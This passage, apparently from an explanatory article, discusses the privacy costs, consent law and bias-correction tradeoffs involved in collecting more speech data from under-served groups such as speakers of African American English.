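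Asking under-served groups for more data can also harm them. They have already put up with more errors, and would now have to spend time fixing the product and give up some privacy. The data can also affect people who never agreed to share theirs, because a company that learns how some members of a group speak or behave can make better guesses about the rest. David Green, an expert on African American English at Howard, told Heldreth that the dialect is "not something people always want to share". Howard owns the recordings, which gives it some control over their use, but a speaker may disagree with its decisions.

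The law restricts some of these choices. According to He and colleagues, as of early 2026 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits companies from processing data about ethnicity or sexual orientation without valid consent. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems, such as hiring software, if processing the data is strictly necessary and the provider protects it. An ordinary voice assistant wouldn't normally count as high-risk, so its developer would usually need people's consent to record their ethnicity for a test panel.

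The EU's Digital Services Act bans manipulative interface designs, and California, Colorado and Connecticut ban companies from using them to collect more data, according to Farronato and colleagues. Lin and Strulov-Shlain say that California's privacy law also bans companies from charging people different prices based on whether they share data. But privacy laws can create gaps in the data, and they currently prevent the Speech Accessibility Project from recruiting in Texas, Washington and its home state of Illinois.

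Florian Schaub, one of the Michigan researchers, thinks people should keep the choice of whether to share their data and developers should adjust their models for the missing data. This respects refusals and doesn't depend on people misunderstanding a default. But in the invented example, reweighting leaves group B's WER at 12.1%, while paying speakers in B for another 40,000 recordings would cut it to 9.1%, provided those speakers sound like the people who refused.
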